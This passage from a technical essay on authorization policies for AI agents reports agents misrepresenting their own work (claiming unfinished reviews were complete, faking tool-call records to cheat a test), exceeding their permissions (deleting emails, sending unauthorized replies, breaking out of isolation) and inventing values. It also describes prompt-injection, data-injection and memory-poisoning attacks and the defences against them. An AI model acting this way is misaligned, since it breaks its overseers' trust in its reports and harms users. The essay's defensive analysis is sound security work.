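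Partial hiding needs a different solution, because nothing appears to be missing. Crampton and Morisset prove a guarantee for sources that return either all the values of an attribute or none. Such a source in effect makes the list of employers a single value, so the woman who works for both firms would need a false list instead of an incomplete one. Without such a source, the policy's author can avoid rules under which an additional value could change the decision from "allow" to "deny", but the policy may then no longer serve its purpose.

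*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) gives the example of an organization with Austrian and French members that doesn't let anyone review a compatriot's document. For a document by an Austrian, one policy denies Austrians and allows everyone else, while another allows French citizens and denies everyone else. The two policies agree on anyone who declares exactly one of these nationalities. A citizen of both countries can get around the first policy by hiding the Austrian nationality. The second policy is "resistant", meaning that adding information to an allowed request never leads to a refusal. But it is resistant only because it allows dual citizens even when they declare both nationalities, and the organization wanted to bar them because of their conflict of interest.

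Griesmayer and Morisset's tool, ATRAP, looks for such weaknesses automatically. It first searches for a pair of requests in which hiding an attribute helps the requester, then for a proof of resistance that the proof assistant Isabelle can check. Its counterexamples and proofs are always correct, but for some policies it finds neither.

### Ignored rules in Cedar

If Cedar tries to read a missing attribute while evaluating a rule, it ignores the rule. As with type errors, the danger is that it ignores a forbid rule. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 still has only one error-handling mode, "Skip", although the developers debated others, according to a comment in the code.

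The blog One Cloud Please gives an example of a forbid rule meant to block connections to an administrative endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. For connections from other networks, the application omits this key instead of setting it to false. The rule therefore raises an error for exactly the connections it should block, and a general permit rule lets them through.

Suppose the shop changed its payment provider last year, and older orders have no `paidFrom` attribute. A customer asks for a refund to a new account:

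| Refund to a new account | `paidFrom` on record | `paidFrom` missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 dollars | Tier 2, waits for approval | Tier 1, runs and is logged |
| 600 dollars | Tier 3, refused | Tier 2, waits for approval |

For the 150-dollar refund, comparing the new account with `resource.paidFrom` raises an error in `other-account`, so Cedar ignores that policy. `small-amount` depends only on the amount, so it still matches, and Cedar allows the refund to run unattended. The 600-dollar refund reaches tier 2 in the same way, because Cedar ignores `other-account-large` and `approval-limit` still matches. Customers choose which order to complain about, so anyone who notices the pattern can pick an old one.

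Declaring `paidFrom` as a required attribute in the shop's schema isn't enough. According to Cedar's current documentation, validation checks policies when somebody creates or loads them and is separate from the evaluation of requests. By default, the application has to make sure its data fits the schema. The validator would therefore accept `other-account`, and an old order would still disable it. The gateway also needs to check the order data against the schema, which Cedar's parsing tools can do, and stop the refund if the check fails.

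Alternatively, the shop could declare `paidFrom` as optional. The validator then rejects any rule that reads the attribute without first checking that it exists. Cedar's documentation suggests conditions such as `principal has numberOfLaptops && principal.numberOfLaptops > 1`. The same pattern in the shop's rule would be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundUnattended", resource)
when { resource has paidFrom && context.account != resource.paidFrom };
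```

This rule passes validation and no longer raises the error. But if `paidFrom` is missing, its condition is false, so the rule doesn't match and the 150-dollar refund still runs unattended. A presence check that is safe in a permit rule can be unsafe in a forbid rule. The shop should make the check part of the exception:

```
@id("other-account")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundUnattended", resource)
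unless { resource has paidFrom && context.account == resource.paidFrom };
```

Cedar now blocks an unattended refund unless it can confirm that the accounts match. If the shop changes `other-account-large` in the same way, the two refunds return to tiers 2 and 3, as the formula for the cautious tier requires.

Even validated policies can raise errors if they refer to an entity missing from the data or if a sum is too large for a 64-bit number. The gateway should therefore fail closed, meaning it refuses or escalates a call when information is missing or a check raises an error. Cedar returns any errors along with its decision, so the gateway can treat an "allow" that comes with an error as a "deny". This also protects the shop against unforeseen errors. But one faulty rule could then stop every refund, and an attacker who learned how to trigger errors could flood the staff with requests for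 approval.

### Context lost between components

A tool call may pass through several programs before it takes effect, and any of them can lose context. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call this security-context discontinuity. For example, one program may label a destination account as coming from a customer's email, and the next may convert the call to a format that has no place for the label.

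They prove a short theorem about such losses. Let $D$ be a decision that depends on a field $f$, and let $\tau$ be a step that removes this field. Because $D$ depends on $f$, there are two versions of a request, $E$ and $E'$, that differ only in $f$ and need different decisions:

$$D(E) \neq D(E') \quad \text{but} \quad \tau(E) = \tau(E')$$

If $\tau$ drops a field that distinguishes two cases needing different decisions, a later program that sees only the output of $\tau$ must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. It can refuse both, risk allowing the wrong one, or recover the missing field from an authenticated record. More careful reasoning doesn't help, because the output no longer contains the information needed to tell the cases apart.

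Zheng and Yang also consider fields that change along the way. A gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias, and an adapter converts the alias into a bank account. If the adapter substitutes an attacker's account, the call still has a valid signature and a permitted tool at the final check. Their prototype, CONTINUITY, requires each program to sign a record of what it received and what it passed on. The adapter can change the destination only with a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the alias to the new account. The prototype rejects invalid signatures and expired permissions, and it escalates the call if an outside value may be legitimate but nobody has vouched for it.

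In tests with 32 kinds of fault across four domains, none of 2,560 attacks caused a harmful effect. All 700 harmless tasks finished, and the prototype escalated all 200 ambiguous ones. In a simpler design, which had a policy check at the gateway and a final permit for the exact action but no connection between them, 65.6% of the attacks succeeded. Zheng and Yang designed the faults around the obligations that CONTINUITY enforces, and the tests used no language model. The results show that the prototype meets its specification, but they do not estimate how often it would stop real attackers. CONTINUITY will also preserve an error in a trusted directory, such as a wrong account.

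### Summaries of long histories

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches this limit, the surrounding software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can lose context without leaving a visible gap. Suppose a manager at the shop tells the agent in the morning not to refund order 7310 while the bank investigates it. If the afternoon's summary omits this message, no presence check will detect the omission, because these checks only test whether fields are missing. The shop should record the hold in its order database, where a rule can require the field.

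*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) examines a more direct effect on policies. It reports tests of Progent, a system in which a model reads the user's request and writes a policy for the agent's tool calls. Progent normally writes one policy per session, but with a fixed policy the agent finished only 7 of 60 tasks that came second in a session. It finished 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request, so Fei and colleagues used that version.

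Progent treats the latest user message as the request. After compaction, that message may be a summary of the earlier conversation. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every one inserted the summary as a user message. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it.

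The new policy included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 test episodes when the summary was in the user's position, but in none of 28 when the same text appeared as the output of a tool.

Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that omitted the attacker's account, 78 still permitted the attacker's transfer, typically because they placed no limit on the recipient. A request with less information can therefore produce a broader permission, which means Progent's policies are not monotone. In another test with policies of this kind, the agent reread the attacker's text and completed the attack in 26 of 80 episodes.

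Fei and colleagues also tested a case in which the user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by the attacker, contained another account number but no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), compared with 59% when the newer GPT-5.5 wrote the policies. Policies based on the user's own words never permitted it.

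A better summary can't fully solve this problem. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system permits payment to an account from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability for an account from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it, then

$$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, their total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the attacker copies the legitimate format perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system must accept both accounts equally often. Injected instructions are easier to recognize because ordinary records don't contain them. Two newer models marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it when it came with an instruction, but rarely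 did so when it appeared as plain data.

Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while a "witnessed-request gate" passes the user's original messages to the policy writer. The gate attaches a cryptographic code to each message on arrival, then checks that the messages are unchanged, in order and complete. If a check fails, the agent gets an empty policy that permits nothing. The completeness check prevents a form of attribute hiding in which an attacker withholds a later message such as "cancel the payment". A version of the gate without this check accepted the shortened message list in all 76 test transcripts.

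In 40 attacked episodes with the summary in the user's position, seven attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. The agent also completed 13 tasks with the gate, compared with 9 without it. These were replayed benchmark sessions with GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and Fei and colleagues have not yet built the gate into a commercial agent. The gate also can't help if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a document contains, because the user's words then don't identify the right one.

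OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026: its reviewer of agent actions no longer treats summaries as the user's words. Fei and colleagues tested a filter based on this rule. Within a single process, it worked as well as the gate, but it accepted old user messages that an attacker had replayed through a file the agent could write.

### Adding facts to a monotone policy

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi point out that a safe language prevents undue access only if "requests tell no lies". This is because a monotone policy requires $\pi(q) \geq \pi(q')$ whenever request $q'$ contains everything in $q$ and some further facts. Adding facts to a request can therefore lower its tier but never raise it, whether or not the facts are true.

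Under the repaired rules, a 150-dollar refund is in tier 2 if the order has no recorded paying account. If an attacker can fill in the empty `paidFrom` field with the destination account, the refund drops to tier 1. Replacing a recorded account with a false one, as in the theft with card B, has the same effect. Monotonicity does not restrict such a replacement, because neither version of the request contains all the information in the other.

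## False context from attackers and from the agent

Suppose a customer falsely claims in a ticket that the shop's finance department has approved a 600-dollar refund. The agent marks the refund as approved in its tool call, and the shop pays because a rule allows approved refunds. The rule is sound and no attribute is missing, but the approval attribute is false.

False context is an untrue value that would make an action appropriate if it were true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe many attacks on agents in this way. For a policy with risk tiers, let $v$ be the true attribute values for a call $a$ and $\hat{v}$ the values that the engine receives. False context means that

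$$\pi(a, \hat{v}) < \pi(a, v)$$

so the call gets a lower tier than it should. An untrue value can also raise the tier, which delays honest customers but does not let a harmful call through.

An injected instruction gives the agent a different task. If a ticket contains an instruction to email the customer list, the resulting call has nothing to do with refunds, and a check that compares actions with the assigned task may catch it. With false context, the agent continues its assigned task but acts on an untrue fact, so the 600-dollar refund looks like any other. The boundary is not sharp, though. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that a command to ignore earlier instructions also relies on a false value, because it implies that its writer is entitled to give the agent orders.

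They take their categories from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by its sender, receiver, subject, type and conditions. For tool calls, it is simpler to sort cases by what the untrue value is about:

| What the value is about | Untrue claim in a ticket | Attribute the policy would read wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is speaking | A manager wrote this part of the ticket | Role of the requester |
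| What was approved | Finance has approved the refund | Approval |
| Which object is meant | Another customer's order belongs to the writer | Owner of the order |
| What happened earlier | The customer has sent the goods back | Return status |

### Data disguised as trusted data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies one way of supplying false context. It divides the data an agent reads into trusted data $D_T$, which a tool or the agent's software generates, and untrusted data $D_U$, which outsiders can write. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address ($D_T$) and the sender writes the body ($D_U$). The model receives both as a single piece of text, with punctuation showing where each field begins and ends.

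In agent data injection, the attacker writes text in an untrusted field that imitates the surrounding format, and the model takes part of it for a trusted field. Ordinary software would keep the two fields apart. Let $I$ be the agent's instructions and $D_A$ the attacker's text. An injected instruction and injected data both begin with text added to $D_U$, but the model treats that text differently:

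$$\text{Instruction:} \quad LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

$$\text{Data:} \quad LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

In the first case, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, and in the second, almost as if a trusted tool had supplied the text.

One of the attacks forges the author of a comment. A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. The attacker posts a comment that appears to contain a second comment, written by the maintainer. The agent then runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer. This worked against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. GitHub still lists the attacker as the author, so a policy engine would get the right value for the author attribute by fetching it from GitHub, but the wrong one by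 taking it from the agent's tool call.

Another attack misleads the agent about which object it is acting on. Text in a product review led browsing agents that had been asked to summarize reviews to click a purchase button. A policy that relied on the agent's description would have classed the click as loading more reviews. Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser were vulnerable, but ChatGPT Atlas was not, because it labels page elements with random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

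Choi and colleagues also falsified the agent's history. They gave a proposed code change a description that looked like a record of the agent having already inspected the code, and the coding agents merged the change without reading it. The false value here is whether a review took place, and the software could have taken the correct value from its actual log of tool calls. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems the researchers reported to them.

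In separate tests, the researchers gave six models structured data, either as JSON or as a summary of a web page, and asked simple questions about it, such as who wrote the first comment. The table gives the share of attacks in which the model returned the attacker's value.

| Model | JSON | Web page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
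| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Newer models have since replaced all six, and their rates may differ. The more lasting result is probably the comparison between injected data and injected instructions. Choi and colleagues ran 108 data attacks and 935 instruction attacks against agents that used GPT-5.2 with various defences. The instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under every defence, and in 0.2% with no added defence at all. The injected data did much better:

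| Defence | Success of injected data |
| --- | --- |
| None added | 49.1% |
| Classifier that screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Separate planning and execution | 40.7% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% |

The classifier flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. The model that compared actions with the request allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks, as one would expect if the agent was still doing its assigned task. It sent the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. Progent did better because some of its policies restricted the arguments that the attacker had changed. Only strict tracking of where each value came from stopped every attack, but agents then completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

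The contrast is somewhat unfair to the defences, because the 935 instruction attacks came from an existing benchmark and developers already train models against attacks of that kind, whereas the 108 data attacks were new. Training on examples of injected data might narrow the gap. Even so, the shop evidently can't infer much about its exposure to false facts from knowing that attacks that inject instructions rarely succeed.

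The tests also expose a weakness in human approval. Claude in Chrome asked users to confirm each click but did not name the element it was about to click. The coding agents explained their actions, but their explanations repeated the forged facts. Staff who approve a tier 2 refund based on the agent's summary could be misled in the same way, so the approval screen should show the order and payment records themselves.

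### Claims of authorization in email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether models and detectors can handle claims about whether a user has authorized a reply. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to someone with an AI email assistant. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which asserts authority in one email and makes a neutral remark or request in the other. For instance, the clause asserting authority might say that company policy has pre-authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments.

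Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two commercial-grade detectors for prompt injection, could hardly tell the versions apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random email with a claim of authority as more suspicious than a random neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector could perhaps learn to recognize such claims, but it would then flag honest ones too, because an email alone rarely shows whether its claims are true.

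The researchers then gave the emails to LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model, and SecAlign-70B, a version of it with extra training to resist prompt injection. In half the tests, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In the other half, the user had asked for replies.

| Model | Email | Sent without the user's authorization | Sent with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
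| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Neutral | 49.8% | 97.3% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Claims authority | 54.0% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | Neutral | 85.1% | 99.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | Claims authority | 88.2% | 99.8% |

The false claims raised the rate of unauthorized replies by only three or four percentage points. Most failures came from models that replied to emails when the user had asked for a summary, whatever those emails claimed. Some neutral emails said that an automated reply would be fine, which may have encouraged the replies. The table is therefore better evidence that these models ignored the limits of the user's request than that false claims of authority persuaded them. It also suggests that training against injected instructions can fail to stop models from exceeding a request, or make the problem worse.

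A further experiment provides stronger evidence about false context. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply the user had not authorized. The attacker saw the assistant's responses and could revise each email up to 15 times. It had three independent attempts at each of 150 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

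The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one example, the assistant recognized the claim of authorization in the original email as an injection. When a revised email presented the same authorization as a quotation from the user, the assistant treated it as the user's own instruction. The most effective emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

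These rates are for an attacker who knows the assistant's system prompt, can observe its responses, and only wants it to send an email. Models may be more careful with a 600-dollar refund. A policy engine could also have checked the claim, because the session's records contained the user's real messages and none of them authorized a reply. But many claims can't be checked against such a record, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions.

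They also tried attacks meant to use only persuasion, such as arguing that silence would lose the user an important client. These succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2 but rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacking model often broke its rules by inventing an agreement, so the 79.0% figure probably overstates how well persuasion works without false facts.

### False memories, plans and conversations

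An earlier study of false histories, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), tested ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The researchers got an agent to send a small amount of real money to an address they supplied simply by asking in a reply on X. Labelling outside text as data stopped this attack.

The defence failed when the false text was already in the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored conversations from all platforms in one place, so the researchers could plant text through Discord and wait for someone to request a transfer on X. The agent then sent the money to the attacker's address, this time on a test network. A policy would have evaluated the transfer using the wrong recipient, although the user's request was genuine.

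The team also built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks. Injected instructions almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model they tested, but false memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases. Training a smaller open model on examples of false memories reduced the success rate of such attacks from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only in tests of single-step tasks.

Some agents keep no memory between tasks but store a plan for the current one. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, added steps to such plans. The false context is that these steps belong to the user's task. Despite defences that curbed ordinary prompt injection, Agent-E disclosed private data in 46% of tests. Browser-use, which has no separate planner, did so in 63% of tests when the researchers altered its memory. The attacks worked best when the added steps seemed to follow naturally from the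 user's request.

False plans changed 94.7% of Agent-E's answers to questions of opinion but only 18.7% of its answers to factual questions. The agent could check a factual claim against what it found on the web, but nothing it found could contradict an opinion. So in the shop, a false claim that a parcel arrived late should be easier to catch than a false claim that a customer was badly treated.

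Both studies placed much of the false text directly in storage, which a real attacker may not be able to reach. Later work examined how it might get there. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), attackers planted a false memory 98% of the time on average, and 60% of the attacks took effect when the memory came up later. Planting was less reliable only in two memory systems that rewrite text before saving it. In *MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents without defences, false memories moved between 55% and 67% of responses toward the attacker's target. The same agents scored above 91% without false memories, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Text from tools and other agents did more damage than text from users. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

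A false value in memory can outlast the attack that put it there. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that investigates a user's login problem. An entry in the support log, sent from an outside address, describes the user as a verified administrator. The agent grants the user administrator rights and records those rights in its memory. In later sessions, a policy that reads the user's role from memory will get "administrator", with no sign that the role came from a log entry sent from outside.

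Apps that share a conversation create a similar problem in a deployed product. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) examines the platform that lets other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT, and shows that one app could write text into the conversation that affected calls to another. When a user later asked for a hotel in Tokyo through an unrelated booking app, ChatGPT searched for Osaka instead. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models tested.

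The booking app received a normal request in which only the city was wrong. A policy at that app would have treated Osaka as the user's choice. It could not have traced the error, because the conversation does not record which app wrote which text. Undocumented options also let an app hide its text from the user. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI, but the options still worked when the paper came out. They regard the shared conversation as the underlying weakness, but it is shared by design so that apps can work together.

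### The agent as a source of false values

The agent can also make an attribute false, even without an attacker. It writes the arguments of every call, chooses the tool, may state the purpose of the action and can change records that the rules later depend on. If the shop added a tool for issuing store credit and gave it looser rules than `issue_refund`, the agent would decide which rules apply by choosing between the two. It could also split a large refund into several small ones, and preventing that requires rules about sequences of calls. An unintentional error in an attribute can lower the tier just as a lie can.

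An agent may invent an argument when a tool fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents stated a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool returned a clear error message, the agents reported the failure. Suppose the shop's order database returns an empty reply and the agent fills in a price of 190 dollars. A rule that compares the refund with the agent's price would then approve an invented amount. An explicit error message would make this less likely, but the engine could avoid the risk altogether by looking up the price itself.

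Agents also misreport their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payment service. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full, and nobody obstructed the agents or told them to lie. The researchers compared the agents' final reports with records of what their tools had returned. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in those records.

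In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. When the agent falsely claimed a review was complete, it missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% when it covered every file.

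Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their figures do not apply to all agents' work. For a policy, the attribute at risk is whether a required check took place. If a rule lets code go live after a complete review, and relies on the agent's report that the review is complete, it will often let through code that was not fully reviewed. In this study, the tool records showed correctly whether the review was complete, and ordinary software could count the files from them without using a model.

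Delegating work to other agents does not solve this. When the researchers required the main agent to delegate, more reviews covered every file, but 83 to 100% of the incomplete reviews still failed to disclose the gap, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can pass on such claims without verifying them. A policy that takes "reviewed by a second agent" as an input may therefore be relying on the second agent's mistake, as reported by the first.

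Users also report that agents give false context in everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described online. In 10.3% of the reports, an agent misrepresented what it had done, and in 3.2% it misrepresented the state of its environment. People mainly post about things that go wrong, so these figures do not measure how often agents make false statements. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects individual incidents from public sources. One agent twice falsely confirmed that it had completed a task, and the user lost data. Another presented results from trading tests that it had never run. Over several months, the chatbot Grok gave a user invented ticket numbers and review times for edits to an online encyclopedia. Such false statements could have satisfied a rule that required a completed test or an open review ticket.

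### Permissions that nobody granted

An agent's memory can record permissions that the agent never had. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer who may spend up to 6,000 dollars on lunches and coffee from a caterer. A later message limits the permission to lunches. The purchasing system then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", which is only a category label. The agent's memory records the label as part of the permission, and the agent orders 6,000 dollars' worth of refreshments. A policy that read the buyer's permission from this memory would approve the order.

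To measure such errors, Cerruti and colleagues had seven models summarize company histories that contained no attacks. Two other models then received requests along with the summaries. A hidden record showed which requests were really authorized. Let $S$ be the true state of the permissions, $M$ the memory and $q$ the requested action. A false permission exists if

$$A(S, q) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A_M(M, q) = 1$$

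where $A$ is 1 if the action is authorized according to the true state, and $A_M$ is 1 if it is authorized according to the memory.

When the models kept structured records and updated them piece by piece, they recorded false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. When a false permission was in memory, the acting model carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, it did so in only 1 of 390 trials. The acting models followed the permissions in their memory, so improving their behaviour would have made little difference.

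Agents carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorized requests when a model wrote structured records from the whole history at once, but 27.7% with piecemeal updates. One cause was that the models often mistook later messages repeating an outdated permission for new grants. Another was the agent's own logs. When the researchers fed log entries back into the history, the models created 171 permission records based only on those entries, compared with 4 when the entries had neutral content. For example, a model could treat a note that the agent had ordered refreshments as permission to order them.

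Cerruti and colleagues also mention a February 2026 incident that a newspaper reported. An email agent's owner had told it to confirm before acting. That instruction was lost when software condensed the agent's history, and the agent deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Without the instruction, the agent had a false picture of what it was allowed to do, and a policy that determined the owner's consent from the condensed history would have made the same mistake.

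Roles can become false in the same way. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that turn conversations into stored facts. If someone mentions in passing that Alice has become an administrator, the product stores this as a plain statement about her role. In one test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session that the agent never saw. An agent that relied on the stored facts granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other, although she was entitled to none of that access. The test used only 16 requests per product, and Kwon constructed them all.

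In further tests, the wording of a memory affected decisions much more than its stated source. Five models usually granted access if the memory contained an unqualified claim that Alice was an administrator, and attributing the claim to a user rarely changed that. Words such as "probably" made them far more cautious. Rewriting text before storage sometimes destroys an attacker's planted text, but it can also do harm by removing the doubt from an honest remark. In Kwon's tests, the agent stopped granting access wrongly when it could check the role in a reliable company directory.

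An agent can also treat authorization for one request as covering another in the same message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorized an internal task, such as creating a ticket, but not a message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A policy with one approval attribute for the whole thread would allow the same mistake, so each action needs its own approval attribute.

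### Records and approvals that the agent can change

Looking up a value in a database helps only if the agent did not write it. Suppose the shop lets the agent update orders, and a rule allows refunds once an order's status is "returned". An agent trying to resolve a complaint may set the status itself and then request the refund. The engine reads the status from the shop's database, but the value is as unreliable as an argument the agent supplies in a tool call.

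Approvals have this weakness too. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) examines an agent that handles office documents and needs an approval token, a piece of data that shows permission for an operation. When the document service refuses a request, the agent may treat getting a token as a routine way to fix the error. It obtains one from the approval service and gives it to the document service. The token is valid in form, so a policy that checks only for a valid token treats the action as approved, even if nobody considered whether it should go ahead.

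A second AI agent is not necessarily a safer approver. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes tests in which one agent sought approval from another. The second agent approved 40 to 44% of requests when the first had made a false claim, compared with 27% when it had not. The difference varied widely between settings, from 32 percentage points (48% against 16%) to 4 (48% against 44%). The first agent was deliberately trying to influence the second, and requests with false claims may have differed in other ways, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the claims. But if the shop used such an agent to approve tier 2 requests, the approvals could rest on the same false context as the requests.

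Even records of past tool calls can be false if the agent can write to them. Smyth and colleagues recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, meant to run in isolation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the test's scoring system to inspect their records and experimented with altering them. The evaluation organization METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. If a rule relies on such a record to confirm that the agent checked a payment, a faked entry would satisfy it. The shop's gateway should write the log itself and store it where the agent cannot change it.

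## Deciding on context the attacker cannot write

False context does harm by lowering an action's risk tier. The shop can write its rules so that nothing in a ticket ever makes a decision more lenient, even though it can't stop customers from lying in tickets or the agent from repeating what it reads.

### Grant integrity

Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Pincer*, define this property for a system that decides which files a coding agent may open. A decision procedure $D$ has grant integrity if, for every $r$,

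$$D(\text{tctx}, \text{actx}, \text{uctx};\, r) = \text{grant} \;\Rightarrow\; D(\text{tctx}, \text{actx}, \bot;\, r) = \text{grant}$$

Here tctx is trusted context, which comes entirely from a trusted party such as the user. The middle term, actx, is untrusted information that the system has stripped of its meaning. The term uctx is untrusted context, which an attacker may have influenced, and $\bot$ stands for its absence. The variable $r$ fixes the random choices of the procedure $D$, so that both sides describe the same run even if $D$ is a language model. If the procedure grants a request after reading untrusted context, it would also have granted the request without it, so untrusted context can cause a refusal but never a grant.

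The definition extends naturally to tiers. Let $T$ be the trusted attributes for a call $a$ and $U$ the untrusted ones. The policy must satisfy

$$\pi(a, T, U) \geq \pi(a, T, \bot) \quad \text{for every } U$$

so untrusted context may raise a tier but never lower it. If the only tiers are "run" and "refuse", this is grant integrity again.

One way to build such a policy is to compute a base tier $f(a, T)$ from trusted attributes alone. A second set of rules may read everything and returns a tier $g(a, T, U)$, which is 0 when $U$ is empty. The engine takes the higher of the two:

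$$\pi(a, T, U) = \max\big(f(a, T),\; g(a, T, U)\big) \geq f(a, T) = \pi(a, T, \bot)$$

A prompt injection changes $U$ but not $T$, so the tier of call $a$ is at least $f(a, T)$ whatever the attacker writes. In Cedar, the shop can get the same result by keeping untrusted attributes out of permit policies and using them in forbid policies only where their presence makes the policy match.

Grant integrity is in tension with monotonicity, under which adding facts to a request never raises its tier. Grant integrity requires $\pi(a, T, U) \geq \pi(a, T, \bot)$ and monotonicity requires $\pi(a, T, U) \leq \pi(a, T, \bot)$. If a policy had both properties, the two sides would be equal and the untrusted facts would have no effect. The shop can still require monotonicity for trusted attributes. For untrusted ones, it has to accept that an attacker may withhold a warning, which at worst returns the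 call to its base tier.

Attackers can also raise tiers, which can waste the staff's time even though the inequality protects the shop's money. Suppose the shop sends a refund to tier 2 whenever the ticket mentions a stolen card. Anyone can open a few hundred tickets with that phrase, and honest customers then wait behind them in the approval queue.

### When the agent is compromised

The proof assumes a fixed call $a$, but the agent writes the call, and an injection can make it write a different one. The engine would still give the new call the correct tier. Suppose text in a ticket leads the agent to refund 150 dollars to the card that paid, when no refund is owed. The base tier is 1, with no untrusted attribute having lowered it, and tier 1 calls run unattended. The base rules therefore need a trusted attribute for what the shop owes.

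Rathee and colleagues face the same difficulty with files. They assume that the attacker fully controls the agent, which makes every request untrusted. But the system can't ignore the request, since it names the file the system must decide on. They argue that no procedure could do better than guess if it used only trusted context.

File names are dangerous because an attacker can choose them. In one example, an attacker adds a file called `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a code project that the user shares with others. Later the user asks for a summary of some tax documents, the agent requests this file, and the name makes the request look reasonable.

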